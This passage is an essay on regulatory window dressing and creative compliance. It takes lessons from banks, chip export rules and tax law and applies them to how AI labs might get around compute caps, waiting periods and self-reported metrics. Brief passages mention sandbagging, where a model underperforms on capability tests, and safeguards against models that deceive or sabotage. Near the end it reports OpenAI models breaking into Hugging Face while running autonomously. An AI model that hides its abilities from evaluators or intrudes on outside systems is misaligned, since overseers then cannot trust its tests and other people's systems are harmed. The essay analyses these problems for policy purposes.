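A bank can lower its leverage for a day without questionable accounting by actually lending and borrowing less that day. *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (Munyan, 2015) used confidential US data on daily repo borrowing from July 2008 to July 2014. It found that before each quarter-end, non-US banks withdrew an average of $170 billion, about 10% of the market, from one large part of the repo market, and returned afterwards. By comparison, that part of the market shrank by $76 billion during the turmoil of 2008.

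The reporting rules seem to explain the dips. American banks, which showed no comparable dip, had to report averages for the quarter as well as figures for its last day, while the foreign banks reported only the last day. To check whether the dips came instead from lenders who needed their cash at quarter-end, Munyan compared how much the same lender placed with different banks. Munyan found that the borrowing banks were responsible, and that those with higher leverage in the previous quarter cut back more.

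Unlike Lehman, these banks appeared to sell the bonds outright, with no obligation to buy them back. Their quarter-end figures were true but not typical of the quarter.

Bassi, Behn and colleagues, in *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, found the same habit at 36 large euro-area banks between 2016 and 2021. The banks' repo borrowing fell by about 12.5% (€66 billion) before an ordinary quarter-end and by up to 25% (€132 billion) before a year-end. The timing is their most persuasive evidence. Banks began to cut each type of repo just when a new loan would still have been outstanding on the reporting date: two-week repos ten or eleven trading days before, one-week repos five or six days before, and overnight repos only in the last two days.

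The year-end dip is larger because regulators also use year-end data to decide how much extra capital the world's most important banks must hold. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, found sizeable year-end adjustments, particularly in derivatives, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) proposed in March replacing several year-end figures with annual averages. The Basel Committee published its own final measures in October, as the Bank for International Settlements' *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework* (2026) announced. By December the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise its surcharge rule, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. Regulators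 have been slow to make this fairly obvious fix, since the Committee first criticised window dressing of the leverage ratio in 2018.

### Daily averages in Britain

Britain made this fix earlier. Until the end of 2016, its largest banks could calculate their leverage ratio from their assets on the last day of each month. From January 2017 they had to use a daily average. The change affected only four of the sixteen dealers in the market for repos backed by British government bonds, so economists could compare them with the other twelve.

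Van Horen and Kotidis (2018) found in *Repo Market Functioning* that the four affected dealers had cut their repo borrowing at every month-end before the change and stopped doing so after it. The other twelve behaved as before. Averaging therefore removed the month-end dips, and it also made the limit constrain the affected dealers all the time instead of for a few days. In a blog version of the paper, Kotidis and van Horen (2018) add that the affected dealers took 27% less repo from their clients, while the unaffected dealers took 14% more.

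The burden fell mainly on small clients, whom the affected dealers dropped first. Without other dealers to turn to, these clients would have placed £2.9 billion less cash in the market. But foreign dealers not subject to the new rule took on much of the business, and their share rose from 39% to 49%. If a regulator required daily averages from one AI lab but not from its rivals, some work would probably move to the rivals.

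The British rule also left a gap, because banks still measured their capital and off-balance-sheet commitments at month-end. A 15% compute cap would have a similar gap unless the regulator averaged both the hours spent on capabilities research and the total hours available. If the regulator took the total from a single day's count of chips, the example lab could rent another 200,000 for that day and raise its allowance from 150,000 chips to 180,000. At $2 per chip per hour, the rental would cost $9.6 million.

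Banks have a reasonable objection to averaging. Derivatives dealers accumulate offsetting contracts and periodically cancel them in batches. SIFMA's *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rule*, a submission from bank trade groups, argues that daily averages would overstate a bank's position by counting the build-up between batches, and asks for monthly values. A lab could similarly object to a two-week reporting period, because a large training run might fill one period and leave the next almost empty. A longer period would be fairer to that lab but would allow more bunching. Under an annual average, the example lab could devote 60% of its chips to capabilities research for three months and none for the other nine. It would use no more computing power over the year, but it would make its advances sooner, which a speed limit is meant to prevent.

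### One day in fourteen

A lab would probably time its work around inspections, though this is an inference from banking. Dean and Larsen's complete logs would make this ineffective, but a regulator with fewer staff might inspect the lab's machines only on the last day of each two-week period.

Suppose the example lab knows this. It runs capabilities research on 600,000 chips for 13 days and on 150,000 chips on the fourteenth.

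| | Capabilities chips | Capabilities hours |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days without inspection | 600,000 | 187.2 million |
| Inspection day | 150,000 | 3.6 million |
| Whole period | about 568,000 on average | 190.8 million |
| Allowed under the 15% cap | 150,000 | 50.4 million |

The inspector sees 15%, but the average is about 57%. By Greenblatt's formula, software progress would be about 1.8 times as fast as under honest compliance if research labour stayed the same, and nearly 3.8 times as fast if labour grew in proportion to the chips. None of the example lab's other moves so far would speed up progress nearly as much.

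This would not be difficult for the lab. Training programs regularly save their progress, so engineers can pause a run and resume it a day later. The lab could use the freed chips that day to handle customers' less urgent requests. Window dressing would cost a lab less than it costs a bank, which has to sell bonds and disappoint its clients when it leaves the repo market for a few days.

The regulator could inspect on unannounced days instead. A lab that exceeded the cap on 13 days in 14 would have a 93% chance of being over it on a randomly chosen day. But a secret timetable can leak, and a regulator with complete logs doesn't need one. Adding up the hours works better, and for a compute cap it almost completely solves the problem, as long as the logs are accurate and the period is short.

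### Chips built to fit an export limit

Averaging cannot bring an item under a threshold that applies to each item separately. The October 2022 limits on exports to China covered only chips that both scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. They covered Nvidia's A100, which scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

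By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The following year it offered the H800, a version of its newer H100 with slower connections between chips but the same processing score, which was more than three times the limit. Slower connections hamper large training runs, but good engineers can work around much of the problem. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

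Nvidia did this openly, and could fairly say that it relied on a precise published test. But the rule was meant to keep China from training very capable models, and the H800 was a good chip for training them.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the test's condition about data exchange, so that processing performance alone could bring a chip under the rule. It also added a measure of performance per square millimetre of chip, which prevented designers from splitting one powerful chip into several weaker ones. The A800 and H800 both came under the revised rule. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just below a threshold of 2,400. The H20 was a much weaker processor than the H100 but moved data in and out of its memory faster, which helps when running a model for users. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too.

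The first test was easy to escape because it covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could choose whichever was easier to fail. If either condition had been enough, Nvidia would have had to reduce the processing score as well. Regulators face the same choice when they decide which AI models to cover. A developer could escape a rule for models that are both expensive to train and highly capable by staying under either threshold, but would have to stay under both if meeting one were enough to be covered.

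The second, less encouraging lesson is that even a much better metric can leave out something customers want. This one left out memory speed, and Nvidia's engineers found the gap within weeks. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if Nvidia redesigned a chip around a particular line, she would control the new chip the next day. Officials rarely move that quickly, and most would not have drafted an amendment by the end of a 90-day waiting period.

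### What counts as training a model

Laws that single out the most powerful AI models usually identify them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More training compute generally produces a more capable model, so it is a convenient proxy for capability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines ways a developer could build a model with the capabilities a law is meant to cover while keeping its training compute under the legal threshold.

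The simplest way to stay under a compute threshold is to leave later stages of training out of the count. A 2023 American executive order required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it did not make clear whether that total included fine-tuning, which is further training, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. A developer could train a model to just below the threshold and then do the rest of its training as fine-tuning.

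Counting all fine-tuning would catch this, but it would also catch a great many harmless projects. The model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore look for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably makes a model better. They use a published formula in which a model's average error falls as its training compute rises:

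error ∝ compute^−0.15

The error varies by about 1% by chance, so the proposal counts an improvement as real only if the error falls by 2%. That takes 14.4% more compute, since 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144. The proposal rounds this up and would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether it is done all at once or in stages.

Adding up the compute from successive rounds of fine-tuning is right, because otherwise a developer could fine-tune with 14% of the original compute as often as it liked. The 15% threshold looks harder to justify. Pistillo and Villalobos assume that fine-tuning rarely gives a model new general abilities, but they also cite a case in which 0.1% to 1% of the original compute drastically improved a model's results. Labs now get much of their models' reasoning ability from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

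A developer can also make up for less training by letting a model work on a problem for much longer or try it many times. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that running a model with 100 to 1,000 times as much compute saves about 99% of the training compute. This would matter most under a limit on the scale of training runs, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty. A cap on a lab's capabilities compute is harder to get around this way if it also covers the internal inference that supports research, as Dean and Larsen's does.

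Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that loose standards would encourage "creative compliance", and suggest seven principles for the people who write them:

1. Count everything a project used, including data preparation, abandoned versions and any other models trained to help.
2. Leave out free, open resources that other people made.
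3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute, either of which is enough.
7. Update the thresholds and the standards regularly.

Their example of a narrow count is DeepSeek-V3, the model trained on H800s. DeepSeek reported a direct development cost of less than $6 million, which left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the more powerful model whose outputs helped to train V3. DeepSeek was not evading any rule, and it disclosed that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. But the example shows how small a very capable model can look when a developer counts only the final training run.

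The first principle is the most useful against a lab that divides its work. If a lab trains ten versions of a model and keeps the best, counting only that version captures about a tenth of the effort. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended leaving out discarded versions, which Casper and colleagues regard as a loophole. Under the second principle, a developer could publish a half-finished model and then build on it without counting the work already done. Casper and colleagues recognise this, and suggest still counting anything the same developer released in the previous six months or so. The third principle restores the safety exemption, which gives labs a reason to relabel other work as safety research. Casper and colleagues would require a written justification that an auditor can examine, but this safeguard depends on the auditor's judgement.

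Legislators have already adopted some of this. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, so its omission of fine-tuning no longer matters. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total, which the Act's recitals say includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 and includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications that the developer makes to an earlier model. It does not expressly mention the computing used to generate data or to train a teacher model, so a Californian developer has more room than a European one to argue that this computing doesn't count. Both laws impose duties such as safety reporting and neither restricts automated AI research, but a legislature that wanted to restrict it would probably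 borrow their definitions.

### Small updates during a waiting period

Amodei's proposed waiting period would cover only models with "significantly" greater capabilities. Suppose a regulator defines "significantly" as completing at least ten percentage points more of a fixed set of research tasks than the previous model. The example lab can improve its model by 16 points, but it would have to wait 90 days to use a single new model with the full improvement. It makes four updates of four points each instead. No update counts as significantly better than the one before, so the lab's researchers can use each one immediately.

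Labs already update their models often for ordinary reasons, so the lab would not need to change its habits much or explain itself. The loophole could also remove most of the delay Lifland estimated, since he assumed even small updates would have to wait.

Casper and colleagues raise the idea of regulating "model families" instead of single models, though they leave the details to others. The European Commission took a similar approach in its July 2025 guidelines, which treat a developer's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle. This works well for a compute threshold, because the operations used for each update are added to the total. But it could weaken a waiting period. If all four updates count as the same model as the original, and the original finished its wait last year, a lawyer would argue that the updates have finished theirs too.

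A better test would compare each update with the last version that completed a full wait. In the example, the first two updates would bring the total gain to eight points and remain usable. The third would bring it to twelve and trigger a new 90-day wait. The lab would still gain eight points without waiting, and it could dispute the choice of tasks, but it could not keep adding small gains indefinitely without another wait.

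The rule needs to define the start of the wait just as carefully. If the wait runs from the end of training, a lab can start it early by declaring training finished before it is. The example lab could declare its model finished on March 1, straight after pretraining, and spend the next three months on reinforcement learning. When the wait expired on May 30, researchers would start work with a far more capable model than the one declared finished in March. The lab might also use the model before March 1, arguing that an unfinished model is not yet a new model. A regulator could prevent both by covering unfinished versions and restarting the wait whenever later training passed the ten-point line.

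### Teaching the old model

A lab could also improve the older model that its researchers must use during the wait by training it to imitate the new model's answers, a technique called distillation.

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a version for training thresholds. A developer trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses it to make a student model below the threshold that it can sell. They estimate that the student may need only about a tenth of the compute that the same ability would otherwise take. The evidence is rather mixed. The savings they cite range from 60% to a factor of 50, and some of their figures compare model sizes rather than training compute. But even a modest transfer of ability from teacher to student would be useful to a lab that would otherwise have to sit out a waiting period.

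Suppose the example lab's new model finishes training on March 1 and spends two weeks writing worked solutions to research problems. The lab trains the old model on these solutions and has an improved version by March 15, 76 days before the wait ends. It will not match the new model, but it may have much of the new model's skill at the tasks the lab chose.

Whether this breaks the rule depends on the wording. Amodei's proposal would bar a company from using the new model to enhance "future" frontier models, and a lawyer could argue that last year's model is not a future one. Anthropic's 14-day promise also refers to future models. This argument is weak, because the improved version did not exist before March, but banks' lawyers have made many that were at least as weak.

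The better of the repairs Pistillo and Villalobos suggest is to give the student its teacher's status, regardless of the student's own training cost. Under a waiting period, the student would inherit the teacher's release date, so the improved old model would also have to wait until May 30. This avoids arguments about how much ability passed from teacher to student. Dean and Larsen's logs already record whether a model's output goes into training, so an auditor could trace a student to its teacher. The rule would need an exception for trivial amounts of teacher output. Otherwise, a single answer from a new model in a large training dataset could make an old model unavailable for three months.

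The other fix is to count each unit of compute used to train a student model as up to ten units. This works better for thresholds than for waiting periods, and it relies on a conversion factor that nobody has measured well.

### Building up a stock before the limit starts

A lab will know in advance when a limit starts, so it would have the same reason to hurry as the Chinese developers who tried to rent Nvidia chips before the rules tightened. Training data would be the best thing to stockpile, because it takes a lot of computing power to generate and costs little to store.

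Suppose the example lab moves an extra 100,000 chips to generating and checking data for the 90 days before the cap begins, which adds 216 million hours of computing. The cap allows 50.4 million hours every two weeks, so the lab would start with stored data that took the equivalent of 60 days' full allowance to produce. It could then spend its allowance on training and experiments, and an average taken after the starting date would show nothing unusual.

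The European approach to training compute suggests a remedy. It counts the compute used to generate synthetic data toward the model trained on that data, so it matters little when the developer generated it. A compute cap could similarly count the hours spent generating data against a lab's allowance when the lab first trains on it. Applying this to everything a lab had ever generated would be harsh, because the lab could hardly have kept records for a rule nobody had proposed. Tax authorities deal with this problem by applying a new tax to transactions made after the government announces it, even if the law takes effect later. A regulator could likewise apply the rule to data generated after the cap is announced.

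A lab that expected a waiting period would still try to finish training its next model before the law took effect. It would be fair to let the lab use that model, since people have to be allowed to finish what they lawfully began. But the longer the legislature takes between announcing the limit and enforcing it, the more this exemption would weaken the limit.

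## Letting the regulated firm do its own measuring

If the regulator lets a lab do its own measuring, the lab can change the method and carry on with the work, whereas timing work around an inspection leaves the regulator's method unchanged.

Since 2007, bank regulators have let large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and those estimates determine how much capital the banks must hold. Most of the proposed limits would give AI companies at least as much freedom. A lab would choose how to measure automation, test its models, express one type of chip as an equivalent number of another, and classify its computing jobs.

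### How a low estimate saves capital

The first Basel capital standard, agreed in 1988, put assets into a few broad categories. An ordinary corporate loan had a risk weight of 100%, so a bank had to hold $8 million of capital against a $100 million loan whether the borrower was sound or struggling. Struggling borrowers pay more interest, so the rule encouraged risky lending.

The second standard, Basel II, let banks estimate the risk of each loan themselves. Regulators had good reasons for this. A bank knows its borrowers better than an official does, and a bank with safe loans should not need as much capital as one with risky loans. Under the new approach, the bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year. A formula set by the regulators turns that probability into a risk weight, and the risk weight determines the capital:

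capital = 8% × risk weight × size of loan

For an unsecured corporate loan of $100 million, with the regulators' standard assumptions about everything else, the formula gives these results:

| Estimated probability of default | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | $7.4 million |
| 0.5% | 70% | $5.6 million |
| 0.25% | 49% | $4.0 million |

A bank that lowers its estimate of default probability from 1% to 0.5% saves $1.8 million. Lowering it from 0.5% to 0.25% is half as large a change but saves nearly as much, so an underestimate of a given size saves the most on the safest loans. Those underestimates are also the hardest to disprove because defaults are so rare. Among 100 borrowers, a 0.5% probability means an average of one default every two years, and a 0.25% probability means one every four.

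Supervisors had to approve each model, and a bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years. But many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters, and supervisors had to monitor all of them.

### Two banks, one borrower

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied how the change worked in Germany, where 45 of 1,603 banks adopted the new approach. Supervisors approved it for one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years each of these banks had some loans under its own models and others under the old flat weight. The bank estimated default probabilities for all these loans, but the estimates affected its capital requirement only for loans under its own models.

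Suppose a manufacturer borrows from two of these banks, and only one of the loans has moved to the new approach. Both banks estimate how likely the manufacturer is to default within the next year, so their estimates should be similar. Behn and colleagues found that estimates for the same firm in the same year were 22 to 29% lower when they determined the bank's capital requirement, which reduced that requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%.

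The loans that the banks reported as safer were not safer:

| German corporate loans, 2008–2012 | Estimate determines capital | Estimate does not |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks charged more interest on the loans with the lower reported risk, which suggests that their loan officers knew these loans were riskier than reported. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, or 76% more.

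This does not look like fraud. Banks did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new approach. The approved models were better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default, although they underestimated overall risk. The underestimates were larger for loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare the result to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have something to gain from it. A lab's figures could similarly drift in its favour without anyone falsifying them.

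### Honest disagreement

Banks' estimates can also differ for innocent reasons. One bank may have lent to a firm for 20 years, while another knows only its published accounts. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues) links differences between banks' estimates for the same loan to their credit models, private information and incentives. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found wide differences among nine large American banks, but only a few had default estimates that were systematically high or low. If most differences were of this kind, they would largely cancel out.

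The spread of the estimates therefore proves little, and the useful test is whether the low ones come from banks that need them. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, tested this on loans that several banks had made jointly. Using quarterly estimates from 15 banks between 2010 and 2013, they compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. The gap between banks with little capital and those with plenty was as large as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third.

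The link between thin capital and low estimates remained when Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as some being more optimistic than others. It was also stronger for large loans, where a low estimate saves more, and for borrowers without publicly traded shares, whom outsiders find harder to assess. Optimism alone would not easily explain either result. Much of the variation in estimates is probably honest, but the dishonest or careless part is concentrated in banks that are short of capital, whose figures a regulator most needs to trust.

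### When losses exceed the estimate

Regulators can check a bank's estimates more quickly for trading, because each day's profit or loss is known by the evening. Banks report a figure called value at risk. A one-day value at risk of $50 million at 99% confidence means the bank expects to lose more than $50 million on only one trading day in 100. Regulators multiply a ten-day version of this figure by at least three to set the capital requirement. They also count the days when losses exceed the estimate, and a bank with five or more in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher multiplier.

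*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly reports from 2002 to 2013 by large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank that reports its risk accurately should average 0.63 breaches per quarter. The actual average was close to that, at 0.54, but it varied widely by period, from 0.09 in 2002 to 2006 to 1.52 in 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 in 2010 to 2013. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter.

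The financial crisis could have caused both the equity losses and the breaches by surprising some banks more than others. To separate the explanations, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the five-breach line. A bank that has just crossed the line already faces the extra scrutiny, so it has less to lose from another breach than a bank with four. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it, and it is unlikely that their models were that much worse.

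The low numbers in the calm years are a reason to be wary of this kind of check. A bank can underestimate its risk for years without a breach if it has no large losses, and the regulator will see a clean record until markets worsen.

### JPMorgan's new model

JPMorgan Chase halved one reported risk figure in January 2012 by replacing the model that produced it. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes what happened in the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. The office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts.

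The office had a value-at-risk limit of $95 million. In January its portfolio breached that limit and then the limit for the whole bank, and the breach ended after four days only because the bank temporarily raised the limit. On January 30 the bank approved a new model, which cut the office's value at risk from $132 million to $66 million. Someone recommended lowering the limit to $70 million, but the bank did not change it. By the end of March the portfolio had tripled, from $51 billion to $157 billion. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

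The man who designed the new model worked with the traders and had never designed a value-at-risk model before. He ran it on spreadsheets, entering data by hand, and it contained calculation errors that lowered its estimate of risk. The bank withdrew it in May.

The traders had some grounds for wanting a new model. The old one should have produced about a dozen breaches a year, but the new model's designer told investigators that there had been none in the previous year. The traders could honestly argue that the old model overstated risk. But they had no reason to look as hard for ways in which it understated risk, and a quiet year was weak evidence of how accurate it would be in a bad year.

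The bank used this value-at-risk figure for its internal limits and reported it in public filings. The office also planned to change the models that determined its capital. A December 2011 email described how to cut its risk-weighted assets by $13 billion, including $7 billion through model changes. In March 2012, the designer of the value-at-risk model proposed dividing the trades between two books in whichever way produced the lowest capital charge, and called the division "a matter of labeling". Meanwhile, another of the bank's capital models projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over a very bad year, and a risk manager in the office wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage".

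JPMorgan normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months, but did not do so here. The subcommittee recommended investigating models that substantially lower reported risk. An AI regulator could require labs that change a measurement method to report figures from both the old and new methods for a time, and could adjust the limit if the new method gives a lower figure for the same work.

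### Measuring automation

AI labs already publish figures on how much of their research AI performs. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its figures would trigger a limit. The labs therefore have little to gain yet from understating the figures. The prediction that they would understate them under a limit is inferred from banking.

In 2026 Chan and colleagues proposed a set of metrics for automated AI research, which Bodkin and colleagues summarise. The table lists these metrics and the two best-known company figures, with the main choices a lab could make if it measured each one itself.

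| Measure | What the lab could decide |
|---|---|
| AI performance on research tests | Which tasks to set, and how much time and computing power to allow |
| Gains in computing efficiency | Which older model to compare with, and what counts as equal performance |
| Staff views | Whom to ask, and how to word the question |
| Whether oversight catches an AI system told to subvert research | How determined and inventive the simulated attack is |
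| Defects, and the time taken to find them | Which defects are serious, and how hard to look for more |
| Anthropic's share of work that Claude leads | How to divide work into tasks, and how much human time each represents |
| OpenAI's success rate on delegated tasks | Which tasks to delegate, and what counts as success |

Even the choice of units can change the measured share of work led by AI. Suppose agents lead 400 tasks that would each take a person half an hour, and people lead 600 tasks of two hours each. Agents lead 40% of the tasks but only 14% of the hours. Anthropic's weighting by human time is sensible because it keeps large numbers of trivial tasks from inflating the figure. But a lab with a 25% limit on work led by AI would have another reason to prefer hours, since it would exceed the limit if it counted tasks.

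These measures also can't be checked against later events, the way a bank's risk estimates can be checked against loan defaults and trading losses. If a lab reported that AI led 14% of its work, no later event would prove the figure wrong. Burtsev (2026) notes in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that existing tests do not yet identify how an improvement in AI's research ability affects the productivity of later AI development.

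A proposal from the AI Futures Project could partly fill this gap. The government would measure the capabilities of labs' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust its limits on computing power in response. If a lab's models improved much faster than its reported research could explain, the regulator would have grounds to investigate, as bank regulators do when a bank's losses repeatedly exceed its estimate. But the improvement might also come from an unusually good idea, which the lab would want to keep secret.

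### Testing the model

Some limits would apply only to models above a certain capability, so a lab that tested its own model would help decide whether the limit applied. Labs already make such judgements under their own safety policies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, a safety report on an earlier coding model, states that the model "does not reach High capability on AI self-improvement".

If a ten-point gain on a set of research tasks triggered the waiting period, whether the lab had to wait could depend on how it ran the test. With one attempt at each task, the example lab's new model scores 58% and its old one 49%. With five attempts, they score 74% and 60%. Both tests are reasonable, but the lab can use its new model immediately if it runs the first, while the second would make it wait 90 days.

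A company could go further and make a model underperform when tested. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to be able to detect this, for instance by training the model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears. It also recommends keeping some tests private. Even with these precautions, the lab would choose how many attempts and how much time the model gets unless the regulator specified them.

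### Converting chips

Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, the company itself would convert its compute into H100-equivalents. Their sample log includes Nvidia's H100 and GB200, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium2.

The right conversion ratio between chips depends on the job. Nvidia's H200 performs calculations as fast as an H100 but moves data in and out of memory about 1.4 times as fast. Memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can run a trained model, while large training runs depend more on calculation speed. A lab that ran its research agents on 100,000 H200s could therefore justify reporting either 100,000 or 140,000 H100-equivalents.

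Suppose the example lab uses 187,500 H100-equivalents for capabilities research but reports 150,000, by understating the computing power of those chips by a fifth. It also overstates its other chips by about 5%, which keeps its reported total at one million and lowers the reported capabilities share from 18.75% to 15%. The lab has to treat its chips unequally, because understating every chip by a fifth would shrink the total in the same proportion and leave the share at 18.75%.

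| | Actual H100-equivalents | Reported H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 187,500 | 150,000 |
| Everything else | 812,500 | 850,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Capabilities share | 18.75% | 15% |

By Greenblatt's formula, the extra 37,500 would make software progress about 1.11 times as fast as under honest compliance if research labour stayed the same, or 1.25 times as fast if labour grew in proportion. Most of the lab's other moves would gain it more, but this one requires no false project descriptions or outside partner. An auditor who checked every job in the log would find that each ran on the stated chip for the stated time.

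A regulator could publish one ratio for each type of chip and require every lab to use it. Labs would then prefer chips whose performance the official ratio understated, much as Nvidia's customers valued the memory speed that the export rules did not count. Chips that a lab designs for itself would be harder to rate, since the lab would know far more about their performance than the regulator. Prices would be a useful check. If a lab pays 30% more to rent one chip than another but reports them as equal, it should have to explain why, just as a bank should explain a high interest rate on a loan it calls safe.

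### Sorting jobs by machine

A lab that built the AI classifier for sorting its own computing jobs could lower its reported capabilities share without misdescribing any project.

Suppose the classifier scores each job from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be capabilities work, and the example lab counts every job that scores at least 50. Those jobs occupy 190,000 H100-equivalents, which is over the cap. If the lab raises the cutoff to 70, the counted jobs occupy only 150,000, and the lab complies even though its chips are doing the same work as before.

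Some of the excluded jobs will be harmless, so the lab can truthfully say that it has reduced false alarms. Its engineers will hear about false alarms anyway, because a team will complain if its safety experiment counts against the cap. Nobody inside the lab has the same reason to complain about a capabilities job that the classifier missed. An auditor should therefore check a sample of jobs by hand and measure both kinds of error, weighted by computing power.

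Regulators could also ask every lab to classify the same set of invented jobs. Plosser and Santos mention a British exercise in which the regulator compared banks' estimates for a hypothetical portfolio of loans. Comparing the labs' answers would reveal an unusually lenient classifier, though a lab might classify the invented jobs more carefully than its own.

### A company interpreting its own rules

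OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 led to a dispute over a measurement and the meaning of a rule, both of which were OpenAI's responsibility. California's SB 53, which had taken effect the month before, requires large AI companies to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, but leaves much of the content to them. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* complains that companies both write the standards for their work and judge whether they have met them.

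GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated a "High" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating required safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It had included this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model.

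OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. The company had no definitive test for this, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not rule out autonomy this way, because a less advanced predecessor already led public rankings for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI's interpretation may be what the framework's drafters intended, and the company stated it openly. A model that can't work alone for long also has less opportunity for sabotage. But OpenAI settled the ambiguity in its own favour when it released the model, then used its own tests to decide that the condition was not met. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the text did not look ambiguous to him. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling on the allegation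 has come to light. The release is not a proven breach, or even a proven case of creative compliance.

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, reportedly operating independently for days. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes the Midas Project's founder asking where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. Several experts thought the models had reached the "Critical" level of OpenAI's framework, at which the company had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. But the definition refers to finding security flaws "of all severity levels", and the founder acknowledged that this left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the level but promised a technical report.

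In contract law, a court may interpret an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. If regulators did the same with safety frameworks, a company would gain nothing from its own unclear wording. It might respond by writing more clearly or promising less.

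## Human approval that exists only on paper

A rule that requires a human decision is easier to satisfy than one that requires a lab to report its own measurements, because the lab needs only a signature. It can let AI agents do the research and make the choices, have an employee approve the results, and truthfully report that a person approved every one.

Tax courts have dealt with a similar problem for over a century, because the tax a company owes can depend on where its directors make their decisions.

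### Board meetings in low-tax places

British courts treat a foreign company as resident in Britain if its "central management and control" is there. The House of Lords, then the highest court, applied this test in 1906 to De Beers, a diamond company with its mines, head office and shareholders' meetings in South Africa. Most of the directors lived in England, and they settled nearly everything important at meetings in London, so the court ruled that De Beers was resident in Britain. Corporate groups that wanted a subsidiary to be resident elsewhere therefore appointed directors in a low-tax place and held its board meetings there.

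This doesn't work if the directors do nothing. In a case reported in 1960, three Kenyan subsidiaries were resident in Britain because their boards had stood aside while the parent company in London ran them. Residence is harder to decide when directors meet and sign whatever the group's advisers send them.

*Wood & Anor v Inspector of Taxes* (2006), a Court of Appeal case usually called Wood v Holden, concerned a couple selling a chain of card shops. Their advisers, Price Waterhouse, routed part of the sale through a Dutch company, Eulalia, to avoid British capital gains tax. Eulalia's only director was a trust company belonging to the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. Five days after its appointment in July 1996, the director agreed that Eulalia would buy just under half of the business for £23.7 million, using an interest-free loan from Eulalia's parent company. Eulalia resold the shares three months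 later for £30.8 million. If Eulalia was resident in Britain, the couple owed about £12.3 million in tax.

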